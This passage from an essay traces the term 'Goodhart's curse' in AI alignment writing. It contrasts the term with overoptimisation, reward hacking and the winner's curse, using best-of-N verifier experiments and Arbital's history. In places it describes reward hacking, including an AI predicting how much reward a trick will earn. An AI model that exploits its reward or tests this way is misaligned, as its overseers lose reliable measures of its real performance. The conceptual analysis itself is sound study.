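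Researchers have since applied the same name to a much more sudden failure. In an experiment in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier chooses the best of N answers. True reward peaks near N = 512 and falls to 0.10 at N = 2,048, while the verifier's score keeps rising. When a program checks the answers by executing them, true reward rises steadily to 0.83. The paper calls the learned verifier's failure both "Goodharting" and the "overoptimization signature" of Gao and colleagues. But under their formula, about 98% of the peak gain would remain at N = 2,048. Both curves rise and then fall, but the collapse probably has a different cause. A few wrong answers that the verifier scores above all others would produce such a collapse, much as the single bad number did in Garrabrant's example.

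*Proof-Carrying Cognition* also argues that reality is the only reward function that can't be gamed. Selecting directly for the true value indeed can't be overoptimisation. But running a program shows only whether it passes the tests somebody chose, and those tests may be a poor proxy for what its users need.

Taken literally, Goodhart's curse covers more cases than either overoptimisation or reward hacking as Laidlaw and colleagues define it. It applies in the normal model, where neither of the other terms does because searching further still improves the result. The fall to 0.10 in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* is overoptimisation whatever caused it, but it is reward hacking under that definition only if a single answer chosen without the verifier would have done better than 0.10.

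Reward hacking also needs no noise, because an AI may predict exactly how much reward a trick will earn.

### The winner's curse without noise

"Winner's curse" refers to a statistical cause, and at least one recent paper uses it to mean almost the same thing as Yudkowsky's term. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) is about organisations that fit a model to past data, choose the treatment that the model rates highest and then report the predicted benefit. In a constructed example, a straight-line model recommends the highest available treatment level and predicts a substantial benefit, but the actual benefit is zero.

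The usual precautions don't help here. The model is accurate, stable and well calibrated overall, past treatments were assigned at random, and the analysts used separate cases for choosing and forecasting. In Smith and Winkler's setting, a second, independent estimate would have removed the bias from the forecast. But this model has the wrong shape, so fresh data can reproduce the mistake. Optimising moves the decision to a region with little data, where the model is much less accurate than it is overall.

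Garrabrant would call this extremal Goodhart. It is closer than the original winner's curse to what Yudkowsky had in mind, because selection exploits an error in the model itself and not only bad luck in a sample. The overestimate can be arbitrarily large, but the treatment in this example is useless rather than harmful.

### Why the term stayed rare

LessWrong's staff suggest one explanation, writing that most of the Arbital articles had fewer readers than they deserved, "perhaps because the platform didn't take off". They are describing the whole site rather than this article, but the timing fits, since Arbital's developers gave up on it around the time Yudkowsky named the curse. An independent mirror kept the articles readable, though, and the staff list corrigibility and instrumental convergence among the Arbital ideas that did become well known. Those terms also circulated elsewhere,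 so readers could find them without Arbital.

The other explanations are inferences, because no writer seems to have said why they avoided the term. The strongest is that Garrabrant replaced it. LessWrong lists *Goodhart Taxonomy* as posted at 16:38 on 30 December 2017 and the older post on the three levels at 16:41, so most readers there met the replacement at the same time as the original. The paper that followed gave academics something to cite. Manheim and Garrabrant justified the paper partly by complaining that ambiguous terminology had hidden the differences between types of failure.

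"Goodhart's law" was also already familiar. OpenAI's researchers could link it to a Wikipedia article, while a writer who used "Goodhart's curse" would first have had to explain both the law and the optimizer's curse.

Machine-learning researchers may have had little use for the term. Someone who plots true reward against optimisation and sees it fall can call the result "overoptimisation" without committing to a cause, whereas "Goodhart's curse" would imply an explanation that the experiment hadn't tested. Other names from Arbital also failed to catch on. According to the reading list, people would now use "misgeneralization" for what Arbital called a "context disaster", in which an AI behaves well in one setting and badly in another.

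The ambiguity of "Goodhart's curse" is a less convincing explanation. People have used "Goodhart's law" for broken correlations, gaming, noisy estimates and falling true value, and its vagueness doesn't seem to have discouraged them.
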